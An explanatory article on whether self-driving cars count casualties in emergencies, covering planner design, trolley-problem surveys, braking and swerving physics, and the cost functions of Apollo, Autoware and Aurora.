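# How self-driving cars choose a manoeuvre in an emergency, and whether they count casualties

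## What it would mean for a car to count casualties

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates with no human driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such cars as taxis in several American cities and published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in 2026. Over distances like that, some cars will meet emergencies in which no available action is safe for everybody. Many people suppose that the software then estimates how many people each option would kill and chooses the one with the fewest deaths. Engineers could build a car that does this. They could also build one that brakes hard, stays in its lane and never estimates injuries, and a bystander often couldn't tell the two apart.

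### One emergency, from sensors to brakes

A car is moving along a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles a short way ahead. A cyclist is riding close to the car's left side. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, steer left and perhaps hit the cyclist, or combine braking and steering. Its manoeuvre is what it does with its brakes, throttle and steering over the next few seconds.

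Waymo's cars first sense the scene with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lidar captures the scene's three-dimensional shape, cameras capture colours and signs, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. A fast module combines this data to identify separate objects, here a pedestrian and a cyclist, each with a position and a velocity. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov used a nearly identical emergency, an object appearing from behind a parked car, to explain why this module needs to be fast.

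Next the software predicts where everyone will be over the coming seconds. The pedestrian may freeze, keep walking or jump back, each with some probability. The planner then produces candidate trajectories (paths with a speed at each point) and picks one. Many planners use a cost function, a formula that scores each trajectory, and pick the one with the lowest score. Others are learned drivers, neural networks that engineers train on driving data or in simulation to output a trajectory directly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned component that both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectories. A separate safety layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits, traffic law and collision risk, and can block it. Control software then turns the approved trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

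The car repeats this whole cycle many times a second. Heather Roff's Brookings essay *The folly of trolleys* (2018) argues that a car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and never faces one choice with known results. Half a second into the braking, the pedestrian may have stopped, in which case the car chooses a different trajectory. The cycle was also running before the pedestrian appeared, when the car set its speed, so a crash that nothing can prevent in the last second may have been easy to prevent five seconds earlier. After a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school at drop-off time, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the presence of schoolchildren should already have required extra caution.

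### Casualty minimisation as a formula

If a car counts casualties, the counting happens in the planner. Let *a* stand for a possible manoeuvre, and let *i* run over all the people at risk: the pedestrian, the cyclist, the car's passengers, anyone in the vehicles nearby. Casualty minimisation means choosing the *a* that makes this sum as small as possible:

N(a) = Σᵢ P(person i dies or suffers injury | a)

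The vertical bar means "given". Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of casualties, even when people's outcomes are correlated, as they are for two passengers in one car. Each term is the probability of a collision involving that person multiplied by the probability that such a collision injures them. The same sum gives expected harm if it uses a graded estimate of injury instead of a yes or no. A designer who thinks a death is worse than a broken leg has to specify how much worse, so the formula contains a value judgement before the car is driven.

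Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking in the lane leaves a 60% chance of hitting the pedestrian, at a speed low enough that only 30% of such collisions cause injury. The expected number of casualties is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Steering left leaves a 30% chance of hitting the cyclist, but at nearly full speed, where 90% of collisions cause injury, so the expected number is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A casualty-minimising car therefore brakes. A car that minimises only the chance of a collision steers left. A car with the rule "brake and keep to your lane" also brakes, without calculating anything. Seeing the car brake would rule out the collision-minimising rule but would not show which of the other two rules it follows.

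To compute the sum, a car would have to estimate a good deal:

- how many people are present, including those it cannot see, such as children in the back of the next car;
- how each of them will move in response to each manoeuvre;
- how much grip its own tyres have on this piece of road;
- which contacts would follow, second impacts included (a cyclist knocked into the path of a van, say);
- the speed and angle of each impact;
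- the chance that such an impact injures this particular person.

The last item is hard even when studying a crash that has already happened. Waymo (2024) described existing injury models for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars as very limited and mostly confined to the effect of speed. In its own analysis of human drivers' collisions, injury risk also varied with whether the vehicle was turning or going straight.

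In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked with Ford on the ethics of automated driving, says it is "practically impossible" for a car to make this calculation instantaneously, since nobody knows what the other road users will do or how a given impact will turn out. He is right that a car couldn't calculate an exact answer, but it could approximate one. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a research planner that calculates the expected severity of a collision at each predicted moment by integrating a severity function over probability distributions for the other road user's position, heading and speed. An engineer could build a rough count of casualties from similar parts, though this planner doesn't count people.

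### Four designs that "minimise harm" could describe

The phrase is loose enough to cover four quite different arrangements.

1. A count computed while driving. The planner estimates N(a), or something close to it, for every candidate trajectory and takes the lowest.
2. Severity weights without a count. Some collisions cost more than others, depending on speed or on what the car would hit, but the planner never estimates how many people would come to harm.
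3. Rules and general collision penalties. Every collision is bad, and heuristics (fixed rules or priorities) settle the rest.
4. Harm estimates in engineering only. People estimate injuries when they design the system, test it and decide whether to release it. The car on the road does not.

Companies seldom say publicly which of these they mean. In late 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said that the cars worked hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly stationary objects. His statement, reported in the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, fits severity weights and a fixed priority rule equally well. It does not imply that five pedestrians count for more than one. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has published something closer to pure rules. *How Will Self-Driving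 Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) lists five of them, one of which requires the car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. On the street described above, that rule forbids steering into the cyclist, whatever the odds for the pedestrian.

Waymo's use of injury estimates in engineering tests is well documented. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) scores the system on collisions and on injury-causing collisions, and compares both scores with those of a model driver. According to the paper's later version, the model represents an unimpaired human with eyes on the conflict, and the tests run entirely in simulation. The test method does not show whether the car also estimates injuries while driving.

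A count can be hard to distinguish from a set of weights. If a planner adds a fixed penalty for each person its path would hit, the penalty for hitting two pedestrians is twice the penalty for hitting one, and the planner is effectively counting. An assessor should check whether the penalty represents a probability of injury or death, and whether the planner adds it up person by person.

### Where the popular picture comes from

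In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced what became the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nyholm (2023) says in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that the press discovered a self-driving version around 2015, and traces many of the articles to surveys by one group of researchers. In September 2016 the American road safety agency NHTSA asked developers to certify that they had taken ethical considerations into account, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018).

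*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) was the group's first study, and *Science* published it the following year. It reports six online surveys of US residents, who were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, and 67% expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise casualties. The second figure matches the popular belief that self-driving cars count casualties, but it only records respondents' guesses about what manufacturers would do. When respondents imagined a family member in the car with them, their median likelihood of buying a casualty-minimising car was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. This gives manufacturers a commercial motive not to build casualty-minimising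 cars, which is a reason to doubt the respondents' guess.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) ran a far larger study, *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to their online game saw a self-driving car about to crash and picked one of two outcomes in answer to the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one scene, the brakes have failed. Staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. About 2.3 million volunteers took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, and they made 39.61 million decisions. The scenes varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status, species and the number of lives. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

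The sample was self-selected, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that forcing respondents to choose between two groups produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. Even a perfect survey of public opinion would hold no information about software, because no respondent saw any code or watched a car drive. In the scenes, the imaginary car also knew for certain who the people were and who would die. Real cars lack this knowledge, and Awad and colleagues themselves call the assumption "technologically unrealistic". Evidence that a company had adopted the survey's preferences would have to come from the company's design.

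### The short answer, and what could change it

No public evidence shows a deployed car computing expected casualties. The designs that companies describe rely on rules, general collision penalties and trained behaviour, and some may give more weight to collisions likely to hurt someone. Gerdes said in 2023 that manufacturers had generally rejected the utilitarian solution, the one with the fewest deaths. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) observe that automated vehicles often appear to put strict adherence to traffic rules first. Some research planners do compute expected severity, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a component that learns from human feedback, with casualty minimisation as one of its two ethical frameworks. Any particular commercial system probably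 does not count casualties, but this cannot be ruled out. Waymo's accounts of its software, for example, mention no casualty count, but they do not give the planner's full objective either.

Code and detailed designs are the best evidence an assessor can get, because they show whether the planner has a term for injury and whether it sums that term over people. Companies rarely release them, and open research code describes only the research system. A learned driver's behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers, so the assessor needs the training objective as well as the full program. Waymo trains its driver in simulation with rewards and penalties, but has not listed them in its public accounts.

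*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent that Google held, describes multiplying the probability of each "bad event" by a magnitude for its severity and adding up the results, much like the formula above. But the bad events include a passenger's annoyance at repeated lane changes, and the purpose is to decide whether the car should move to get a better view, for instance of a traffic light behind a truck. The patent shows that two inventors described weighted risk sums in 2012, when they filed it, but not that any car used them, let alone in an emergency.

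The law can require or forbid a way of choosing a manoeuvre, but an assessor can't learn from it how a particular car chooses. Crash records give more direct evidence of the car's behaviour, including speeds, braking times and the point of impact. However, they seldom include the trajectories that the planner rejected, and a single crash usually has several possible explanations, as in the braking example.

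Unlike a crash record, a test can change one thing at a time. An assessor can put two pedestrians in the road instead of one, keep everything else the same, and see whether the manoeuvre changes. If it never changes over many such pairs of tests, the car probably isn't counting casualties. If it does change, counting is only one possible explanation, because two people also take up more of the road and leave a narrower gap. If the car is driven by a neural network, researchers can look inside the network for activity that tracks the number of people present. The network may represent that number without using it, so a stronger experiment is to alter the activity and see whether the trajectory changes. Asking a language model what it would do in a dilemma gives much weaker evidence, because the car may not steer according to the model's answer.

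## What braking, steering and sensing leave to choose

A car can choose between victims only if more than one outcome is physically possible. An assessor should first work out whether the car could still have stopped or steered clear, and what its sensors could have detected in time about each person, before asking how its planning software weighed a pedestrian against a cyclist. Working out whether the car could have stopped or steered clear takes only simple arithmetic.

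### Stopping distance and swerving distance

Suppose a car travels at speed v and brakes with a steady deceleration a. It needs v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so its braking distance is

d = v² / 2a

For steering, let s be the car's sideways acceleration. In t seconds it moves ½st² to the side, so a shift of y metres takes √(2y/s) seconds. Meanwhile the car keeps rolling forward at v, and covers

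d = v × √(2y/s)

Doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance but only doubles the distance it needs to swerve. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 m to stop and 11 m to move 2 m sideways, roughly its own width. At 100 km/h, it needs about 48 m to stop but only 23 m to make the same swerve. These figures assume 8 m/s² for hard braking on a dry road and 6 m/s² for a hard swerve.

Braking and steering both begin a short time after a hazard appears. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a delay of 277 milliseconds between sensing and response in the software of an autonomous racing car, and gives 600 to 700 milliseconds as typical for human drivers. Whichever manoeuvre follows, the car first travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay.

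| Speed and manoeuvre | No delay | 0.28 s delay | 0.65 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, brake to a stop | 12 m | 16 m | 21 m |
| 50 km/h, steer 2 m sideways | 11 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| 100 km/h, brake to a stop | 48 m | 56 m | 66 m |
| 100 km/h, steer 2 m sideways | 23 m | 30 m | 41 m |

The delay lengthens both manoeuvres equally, so it never changes which is shorter, but it does raise the speed of any impact. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car hits them at about 21 km/h if it brakes instantly, 35 km/h with the racing car's delay, and 48 km/h with a typical human delay.

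A choice between victims can arise when the pedestrian is too close for the car to stop but far enough away for it to steer round her. Under the figures above, that range of distances spans less than a metre at 50 km/h, and the car crosses it in about a twentieth of a second. At 100 km/h it spans 25 m. If the space beside the pedestrian is empty, the car can steer into it. Avoiding her means hitting someone else only if another person is in that space and the car can't stop before reaching them either.

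The band widens when the pedestrian is barely in the car's path, because the car needs only 6 m to shift half a metre sideways at 50 km/h. It narrows, or vanishes, if the car has to finish the swerve under control. A car that has just moved 2 m over is still moving sideways at nearly 5 m/s. To straighten out in its new lane, it has to reverse the steering halfway through the swerve, which lengthens the manoeuvre to 16 m at 50 km/h and 32 m at 100 km/h. Braking then takes less distance than swerving up to about 67 km/h, compared with 47 km/h for the sideways shift alone.

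More detailed simulations put the changeover from braking to steering in the same speed range. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues compared the last point at which a compact car could brake to avoid a collision with the last point at which it could make a controlled lane change. Braking could start later than steering below 30 km/h, while steering could start later above 60 km/h. Between those speeds, the result depended on how far sideways the car had to move. The difference was often small. At 60 km/h, the simulated car needed 16.8 m to steer around a stationary car directly ahead and 18.2 m to stop.

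### Braking and steering share the same grip

All the forces that slow or turn a car pass through its tyres, and the tyres can supply only so much. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025), a study of automated emergency avoidance, draws this limit as a circle of available acceleration. Its radius is μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². Braking at a and steering at s are together possible only if

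a² + s² ≤ (μg)²

Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras's theorem rather than by simple addition. On a dry road with μ close to 1, braking at 8 m/s² and steering at 6 m/s² would need 10 m/s² in total, slightly more than the tyres can supply. If the tyres can supply only 8 m/s² in total, a car that uses 6 m/s² for steering has 5.3 m/s² left for braking, about a third less than if it didn't swerve.

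On slippery roads, braking distance grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction, but swerving distance grows only in proportion to 1/√μ. On snow, with μ around 0.35, a car at 50 km/h needs 28 m to stop and 15 m to shift sideways by 2 m, if it uses all its grip for one or the other. By these formulas, steering has a bigger advantage on snow than on a dry road. But they leave no margin, so the car slides if it overestimates μ slightly or touches the brakes mid-swerve. Human drivers seldom get near the limit of grip on good roads. In the model of driver steering in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023), the acceleration the driver feels restricts the steering angle more than grip does until μ falls to about 0.285.

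### Davnall's argument for always braking

If swerving uses up grip that the brakes need, perhaps a car should never swerve. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall (2019) defends a version of this view for a well-maintained self-driving car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking, where neither obstacle is a vehicle. She concludes that straight-line braking is always the least risky option, given the information such a car will have.

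Davnall argues that a car's momentum makes it dangerous, so the best thing it can do for everyone is to lose speed quickly. Any steering takes grip away from braking, so the car either hits at a higher speed or exceeds its tyres' limit and skids, and sliding tyres grip less well than rolling ones. A skidding car is harder for other people to predict, and it may spin and take the impact on its side. She cites British data in which a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph was 3% in a frontal collision and 25% in a side impact. Swerving could still be right if the person ahead mattered far more than whoever was to the side, or if many more people stood ahead, but she argues that the car can't know this.

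Davnall is defending a policy for a whole fleet, so one lucky swerve would not refute it. She cites rule 118 of Britain's Highway Code, which similarly tells drivers to brake immediately in an emergency, without locking the wheels. She also quotes the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, whose claim was less absolute than hers. He said in 2016 that the answer was "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

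Davnall assumes that every available path ends in a collision, but in a real emergency a car can often steer into empty road. She does consider an empty car approaching a single pedestrian on a flat, open road, and still recommends braking, because the car can't be sure of the grip or of the verge. The distances above make that recommendation hard to accept at higher speeds. A car at 100 km/h is going far too fast to stop before a pedestrian 35 m away, but it can complete a lane change and straighten out in that distance. If it brakes instead, it hits the pedestrian at about 52 km/h.

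van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, simulated such a case. A car doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) met a pedestrian crossing at walking pace, and the system swerved past her on the right when the car was 0.42 seconds from impact. Even braking at 11 m/s² could not have prevented the collision. By the formula for braking distance, a car that braked that hard from the same point would still have been doing about 53 km/h when it reached her.

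Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car driving at 30 to 72 km/h towards a truck blocking a T-junction. Over 1,165 dry-road combinations of speed and time to collision, braking alone avoided 45% of crashes, while steering, by dodging or a controlled drift, avoided 81%. Average impact speed was 18.9 km/h with braking and about 9 km/h with steering. Above roughly 56 km/h, braking avoided none of the crashes. These results fairly directly contradict the claim that braking is always best. But the simulations did not vary whether anybody stood in the escape path, and the steering strategies needed room. In eight runs that varied the gap beside the truck, dodging never worked when the gap was narrow. With one second to collision, no manoeuvre avoided the truck at any speed once the friction coefficient (μ)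 fell below 0.3.

Other results support Davnall's view. In Esquer and colleagues' simulations, steering alone could not avoid a pedestrian running across the road at 8 km/h, whatever the car's speed, because she kept moving into the space the car was steering towards. Full braking could avoid her at car speeds up to 40 km/h. Real cars also swerve less precisely than simulated ones. When van der Ploeg and colleagues tried a single lane change at 65 km/h in a Renault Espace, using only the steering, the car responded late, overshot and ended up two lanes over. They had not tuned the controller much, and braking the wheels on one side gave a quicker response. Still, overshooting by a lane is close to what Davnall warns about.

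Computing a swerve also takes time. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested how an experimental electric car, travelling at only 5 to 7 m/s, avoided an obstacle that appeared suddenly. The car's planner, running on a modest onboard computer, used optimisation to search for the best path. In the hardest test, with 1.4 seconds to collision, the optimiser found no workable path, so the car used a preset heuristic, steering close to the limit, and avoided the obstacle.

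Developers also treat steering as a possible response. Waymo (2026) benchmarks its cars' behaviour against a computer model of a careful and competent driver, which responds to a hazard by braking, swerving or both. The Kia owner's manual page *Emergency Steering (Driver steering assist)* describes a system that, at about 40 to 85 km/h, helps the driver steer away from vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

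Davnall's policy of braking rather than swerving is a good default on city streets, where braking needs no more room than a controlled swerve and people may be standing on either side. It fails as a universal rule, most clearly at higher speeds when the road alongside is clear. She also admits that the case for it is weaker when other vehicles are involved. Braking does little for a car with a lorry coming at it head-on, and hard braking in front of a tailgater may cause a worse crash than the one it prevents. Her argument about information is stronger than her argument about grip. Steering into an empty lane requires detecting that the lane is empty, which a car's sensors are built to do, whereas steering into one person to spare another requires a good deal of information about both.

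### What sensors cannot settle in time

A car designed to minimise casualties would most need to know how many people it might hit, but its sensors have only a side view of a crowd, so people in front can hide those behind. Davnall imagines three figures in the road and two on the pavement, with perhaps a third or fourth person hidden behind the two. If the car swerved towards the pavement to save one life, it could hit more people than it avoided. People inside another vehicle are even harder to count, especially through tinted glass or at night.

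A count can still be useful when the car can't detect everyone. If it detects eight people ahead and one to the side, there are probably more people ahead, even if it has missed some. Missed people are more likely to change which group is larger when the detected numbers are close, such as three and two. Poor visibility therefore rules out comparing close numbers, but a designer could still build a car that acts on large differences.

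Age and frailty affect how badly a person would be hurt. Davnall points out that a car braking into a group of athletic young adults might do less harm than one swerving into a single elderly person. But the car can't judge age or frailty with any confidence. Clothing hides a person's build, and Davnall cites research on how hard it is to estimate age from appearance. The car could look people up through devices they carry or in official databases, but it would have no time once a crash was imminent. It would have to collect personal data on everyone nearby all the time, which Davnall rejects as a massive breach of privacy.

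Movement is uncertain for a different reason, because people may not have decided yet what to do. Esquer and colleagues assume that a moving pedestrian needs about 1 m to stop. To avoid false alarms, their simulated system waited until the pedestrian was within 1 m of the car, measured sideways. A person running at 8 km/h covers that metre in 0.45 seconds, so waiting for certainty about a runner would use up most of the time the car has to act. A swerve might also change what the runner does. Davnall gives the example of a group of schoolchildren who run into the road and then leap back towards the pavement, into the path of the swerving car.

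The car can measure its own speed well, and speed is one factor in how severe an injury is. In a study that Davnall quotes, a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. Given what the car can measure, this favours using severity weights based on speed over counting casualties.

### Whether dilemmas occur at all

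Some engineers think self-driving cars will almost never have to choose between casualties. Trent Victor, a senior crash-avoidance specialist at Volvo, told IBTimes UK that the cars would slow down or change lanes early enough to be able to resolve any conflict. If a conflict arose anyway, he said, it would leave so little time that the car would mainly brake, and could not steer in the way that many ethical dilemmas suppose. Johansson and Nilsson go further, holding that a self-driving car will always adjust its speed so that it can handle any unexpected event safely, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*.

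The stopping formula shows how much such a guarantee would limit a car's speed. With a delay of 0.28 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car can go no faster than about 25 km/h if it must be able to stop for anyone who steps out from between parked vehicles 5 m ahead. If the person may step out 2 m ahead, the limit is 14 km/h, and it applies on every street with parked cars. According to the virtual-reality study, owners would switch off a car this cautious, and other drivers would take risks to overtake it. Passengers can't switch off a robotaxi, but drivers behind it could still take risks to overtake.

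Caution also can't protect a car from everything others do. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) takes from robotics the idea of an inevitable collision state, a situation in which every path the car could take leads to a collision. A car waiting at a red light, boxed in on both sides, is in that state when a lorry fails to stop behind it. The paper argues that some crashes are unavoidable even for a car with complete knowledge and negligible reaction time.

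A boxed-in car that cannot avoid a crash does not face a dilemma, because it has no other manoeuvre to choose. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) accepts that cases like the trolley problem may be extremely rare, but argues that the machine needs some response to them as long as they are possible. That is true, but the rule "brake and keep to your lane" is already such a response.

Many philosophers have a better reply, based on ordinary driving. A car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry has to take some position in its lane. Moving 20 cm towards the lorry makes the cyclist slightly safer and puts the car's passengers at slightly more risk. The difference is negligible on a single trip, but when a fleet makes the same pass millions of times, a fixed preference in the software leads to a few more injuries in one group and a few fewer in the other. Cars shift small risks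 between people like this all day, and somebody has determined how those risks are divided, deliberately or not.

This counters the engineers' claim that there is nothing ethical to decide. It doesn't show that cars count casualties, since a rule to leave every cyclist 1.5 m of room also shifts risk without estimating anyone's injuries. It does give assessors a reason to examine ordinary driving. If a planner weighs some people's risk more heavily than others', this may be visible in the car's lane position far more often than in its crashes.

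There appears to be no published count of real dilemmas, meaning crashes in which a driver or a car could have chosen between victims. The VVM Project, a German research effort on automated driving, analysed 12,997 urban crashes involving cars and checked each for 166 factors associated with danger, but those factors don't show what options the driver had. To count dilemmas, researchers would have to reconstruct how far away the hazard was when it became visible, how much grip the road offered, and who was standing in each path not taken. It is reasonable to guess that dilemmas hardly ever arise at city speeds, where the range of distances at which a car can steer clear but not stop is so narrow. That guess is less safe for faster roads.

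For a single crash, such as Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica, an assessor can use the car's log to calculate what options the car had. Suppose a log shows that a car travelling at 50 km/h first detected a stationary pedestrian 9 m ahead, directly in its path. With a delay of 0.28 seconds, the car needed 16 m to stop and 15 m to move 2 m sideways. It would have hit her whatever it did, so swerving into a cyclist alongside could not have saved her.

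## How candidate manoeuvres are scored

When the distances allow more than one outcome, a car's planner chooses between them by generating candidate trajectories, checking them against the expected movements of everyone nearby, and scoring them. Apollo and Autoware are open-source driving systems, so anyone can read how they do this. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, has published an outline of its design.

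### Drafting the candidates

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese internet company Baidu, that had driven about 68,000 km in tests by May 2018. It first searches for a path, which is a line along the road, and then for a speed at each point of that path.

To find a path, the software lays rows of points across the road ahead and joins them, row to row, with smooth curves. *开发者说丨动态规划及其在Apollo项目Planning模块的应用* (贺, 2019) annotates an older release of the code, in which the rows extend as far as the car would travel in 8 seconds, with a minimum of 40 m, and are 8 to 15 m apart by default. At 50 km/h this gives seven rows over 111 m. If each row had seven points, there would be 823,543 possible paths. Apollo uses dynamic programming, which keeps only the best-scoring route to each point, so it needs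 to score only a few hundred curves.

In an emergency, the width of the rows matters more than their number. Unless the car is changing lanes or going around an obstacle, every point is at least half the car's width plus 20 cm from the edge of the lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 2 m wide can therefore shift only 55 cm to either side. The 2 m swerve that would clear a pedestrian isn't among these candidates, so the scoring can't select it. Another part of Apollo handles moves into the next lane. It works out the best trajectory for each available lane in parallel, then chooses between lanes by cost and safety rules.

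The speed step uses a graph of distance along the path against time. A pedestrian who will be crossing the path 20 m ahead, between two and four seconds from now, fills a block of this graph. Any line that avoids the block is a speed profile that misses her. On a shallow line the car slows and passes behind her, and on a steep one it gets past before she arrives.

### Checking candidates against predicted movement

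Each step relies on the other, because the place where a car meets a moving object depends on the car's speed. Fan and colleagues describe a car doing 10 m/s and an object coming towards it at the same speed. They will meet 40 m ahead, so the path step plans a move to the right at that point. The speed step then slows the car to 5 m/s for the pass. But the slower car will meet the object after only 30 m, so the path step shifts the move to 30 m, and the speed step no longer needs to slow the car at 40 m. A planning cycle takes less than a tenth of a second on average, so the planner can make these corrections quickly.

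Apollo tests for a collision by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the car and each object, and checking whether the car's box overlaps any other. The boxes leave out much of the information relevant to casualties, such as how many people are on a bus or how old a pedestrian is.

The *object collision estimator* in an older release of Autoware does little more than this check. It draws the car's box at each point of a planned trajectory and looks for overlap with any obstacle's box. If it finds an overlap, it cuts the trajectory off just before the collision. It doesn't compare obstacles with one another or plan a path around them. When an obstacle is too close for the car to stop in time, the shortened trajectory still amounts to an instruction to stop, regardless of who is in front.

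A planner that estimates expected harm needs to know how uncertain its predictions are. According to Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview*, one obstacle can have several predicted trajectories, each with its own probability. Apollo could in principle use these probabilities to estimate the probability of a collision, which is half of the formula for expected harm, but the obstacle cost in its speed planner doesn't use them.

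### What Apollo's cost functions contain

Fan and colleagues give the cost of a path as a sum:

C_total = C_smooth + C_obs + C_guidance

C_smooth rises with bends and abrupt changes of curvature. C_guidance rises with the square of the car's distance from the ideal line, usually the centre of the lane, and a path that leaves the road incurs a high penalty. C_obs depends on d, the distance between the car's box and an obstacle's:

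- if d is greater than d_n, the cost is zero;
- if d is between d_c and d_n, the cost rises as the car gets closer;
- if d is less than d_c, the cost is C_collision, a large fixed number.

The distance d_c includes a safety buffer, so the collision penalty applies slightly before contact. Fan and colleagues say that the large number helps detect paths that won't work. The formula doesn't include what the obstacle is, how fast the car would hit it or who would be hurt, so a pedestrian and a litter bin at the same distance receive the same penalty.

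The speed planner in a more recent release, Apollo 9.0, has more terms. The technical blog post *Apollo 9.0 速度动态规划决策算法* quotes the code with its settings:

| Term | What raises the cost | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Being where an obstacle is, at the same moment | Infinite |
| Following too closely | Less than 0.2 m behind an obstacle | 1,000 × (shortfall in metres)² |
| Cutting in too closely | Less than 20 m ahead of an obstacle | 1,000 × (shortfall in metres)² |
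| Progress | Path still left to cover | 100 per metre, far more in a lane change |
| Road rules | Exceeding the speed limit, or nearly stopping in a keep-clear zone | Rises with the square of the excess, or a fixed penalty |
| Comfort | Acceleration, braking and jerk (sudden changes in either) | Rises roughly with the square |

These numbers give Apollo a very strong tendency to let other road users go first, though no line of the code states that as a rule. The penalty for being too close behind an obstacle is at most 1,000 × 0.2², or 40, while the penalty for being just in front of one can reach 1,000 × 20², or 400,000. By the code's formula, the discomfort of braking at 8 m/s² for a second adds a penalty of about 127, little more than that for one metre of lost progress, so passenger comfort would hardly ever keep the planner from choosing an emergency stop.

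Because any collision carries an infinite penalty, comfort, progress and the other factors only affect the choice among speed profiles that avoid every collision. If every profile collides with something, they all get the same infinite penalty and the planner can't rank them. It then reports that it failed to find a feasible trajectory, and fallback rules take over. So in a trolley problem, where every option hits someone, this part of Apollo doesn't compare the victims. Apollo's *QP-Spline-ST-Speed Optimizer* defines speed planning as finding a profile that is "collision-free and comfortable", which doesn't distinguish between better and worse collisions.

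Weights can also be misleading without the code around them. *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* lists the default weights for another Apollo planner, the lattice planner, as 5 for collisions along the lane, 10 for progress and 10 for sideways comfort. Each weight multiplies a quantity on its own scale, so these numbers don't mean that Baidu values a smooth ride twice as highly as avoiding a crash. *Apollo Lattice Planner学习记录*, a set of study notes on the code, says the planner also checks its best-scoring trajectory for collisions and road limits before using it, and rejects it if it fails, however comfortable it is.

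### Aurora's proposer and ranker

In Aurora's trucks, one part of the software proposes a broad set of possible behaviours, another part ranks them, and the truck starts on the highest-ranked one (Bagnell, 2024, *AI Alignment*).

The proposer drafts only trajectories that a truck could drive with its steering, throttle and brakes. The ranking applies more complicated requirements, such as not avoiding an expected collision by causing a new one, which is close to the rule that Mobileye has published. Aurora also writes fixed rules for rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way along a motorway, because even expert drivers may never have faced them and may handle them badly. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as another example of a fixed rule.

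Aurora learns most of the ranking from recordings of expert drivers. Bagnell describes a reward R for each trajectory τ, which the company trains so that what the experts did comes out as the most probable choice. In the standard form of the method he names, maximum entropy, the link between reward and probability is

P(τ | scene) = e^R(τ) / Σ e^R(τ′)

where the sum runs over all the proposals τ′. A trajectory with a reward one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Where experts have left no useful example, Aurora's staff label virtual tests, stating which of two behaviours is better.

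A learned reward is a single number, so an assessor can't look up its collision term as they can in Apollo. Training could have taught it to weigh five people more heavily than one if the expert drivers had consistently steered away from the larger group. But expert drivers hardly ever have to choose whom to hit, so their recordings contain almost no examples. The staff's labels are a more likely source of such a weighting, so it would be useful to ask Aurora what instructions it gives its labellers for a virtual test in which both options end in a collision.

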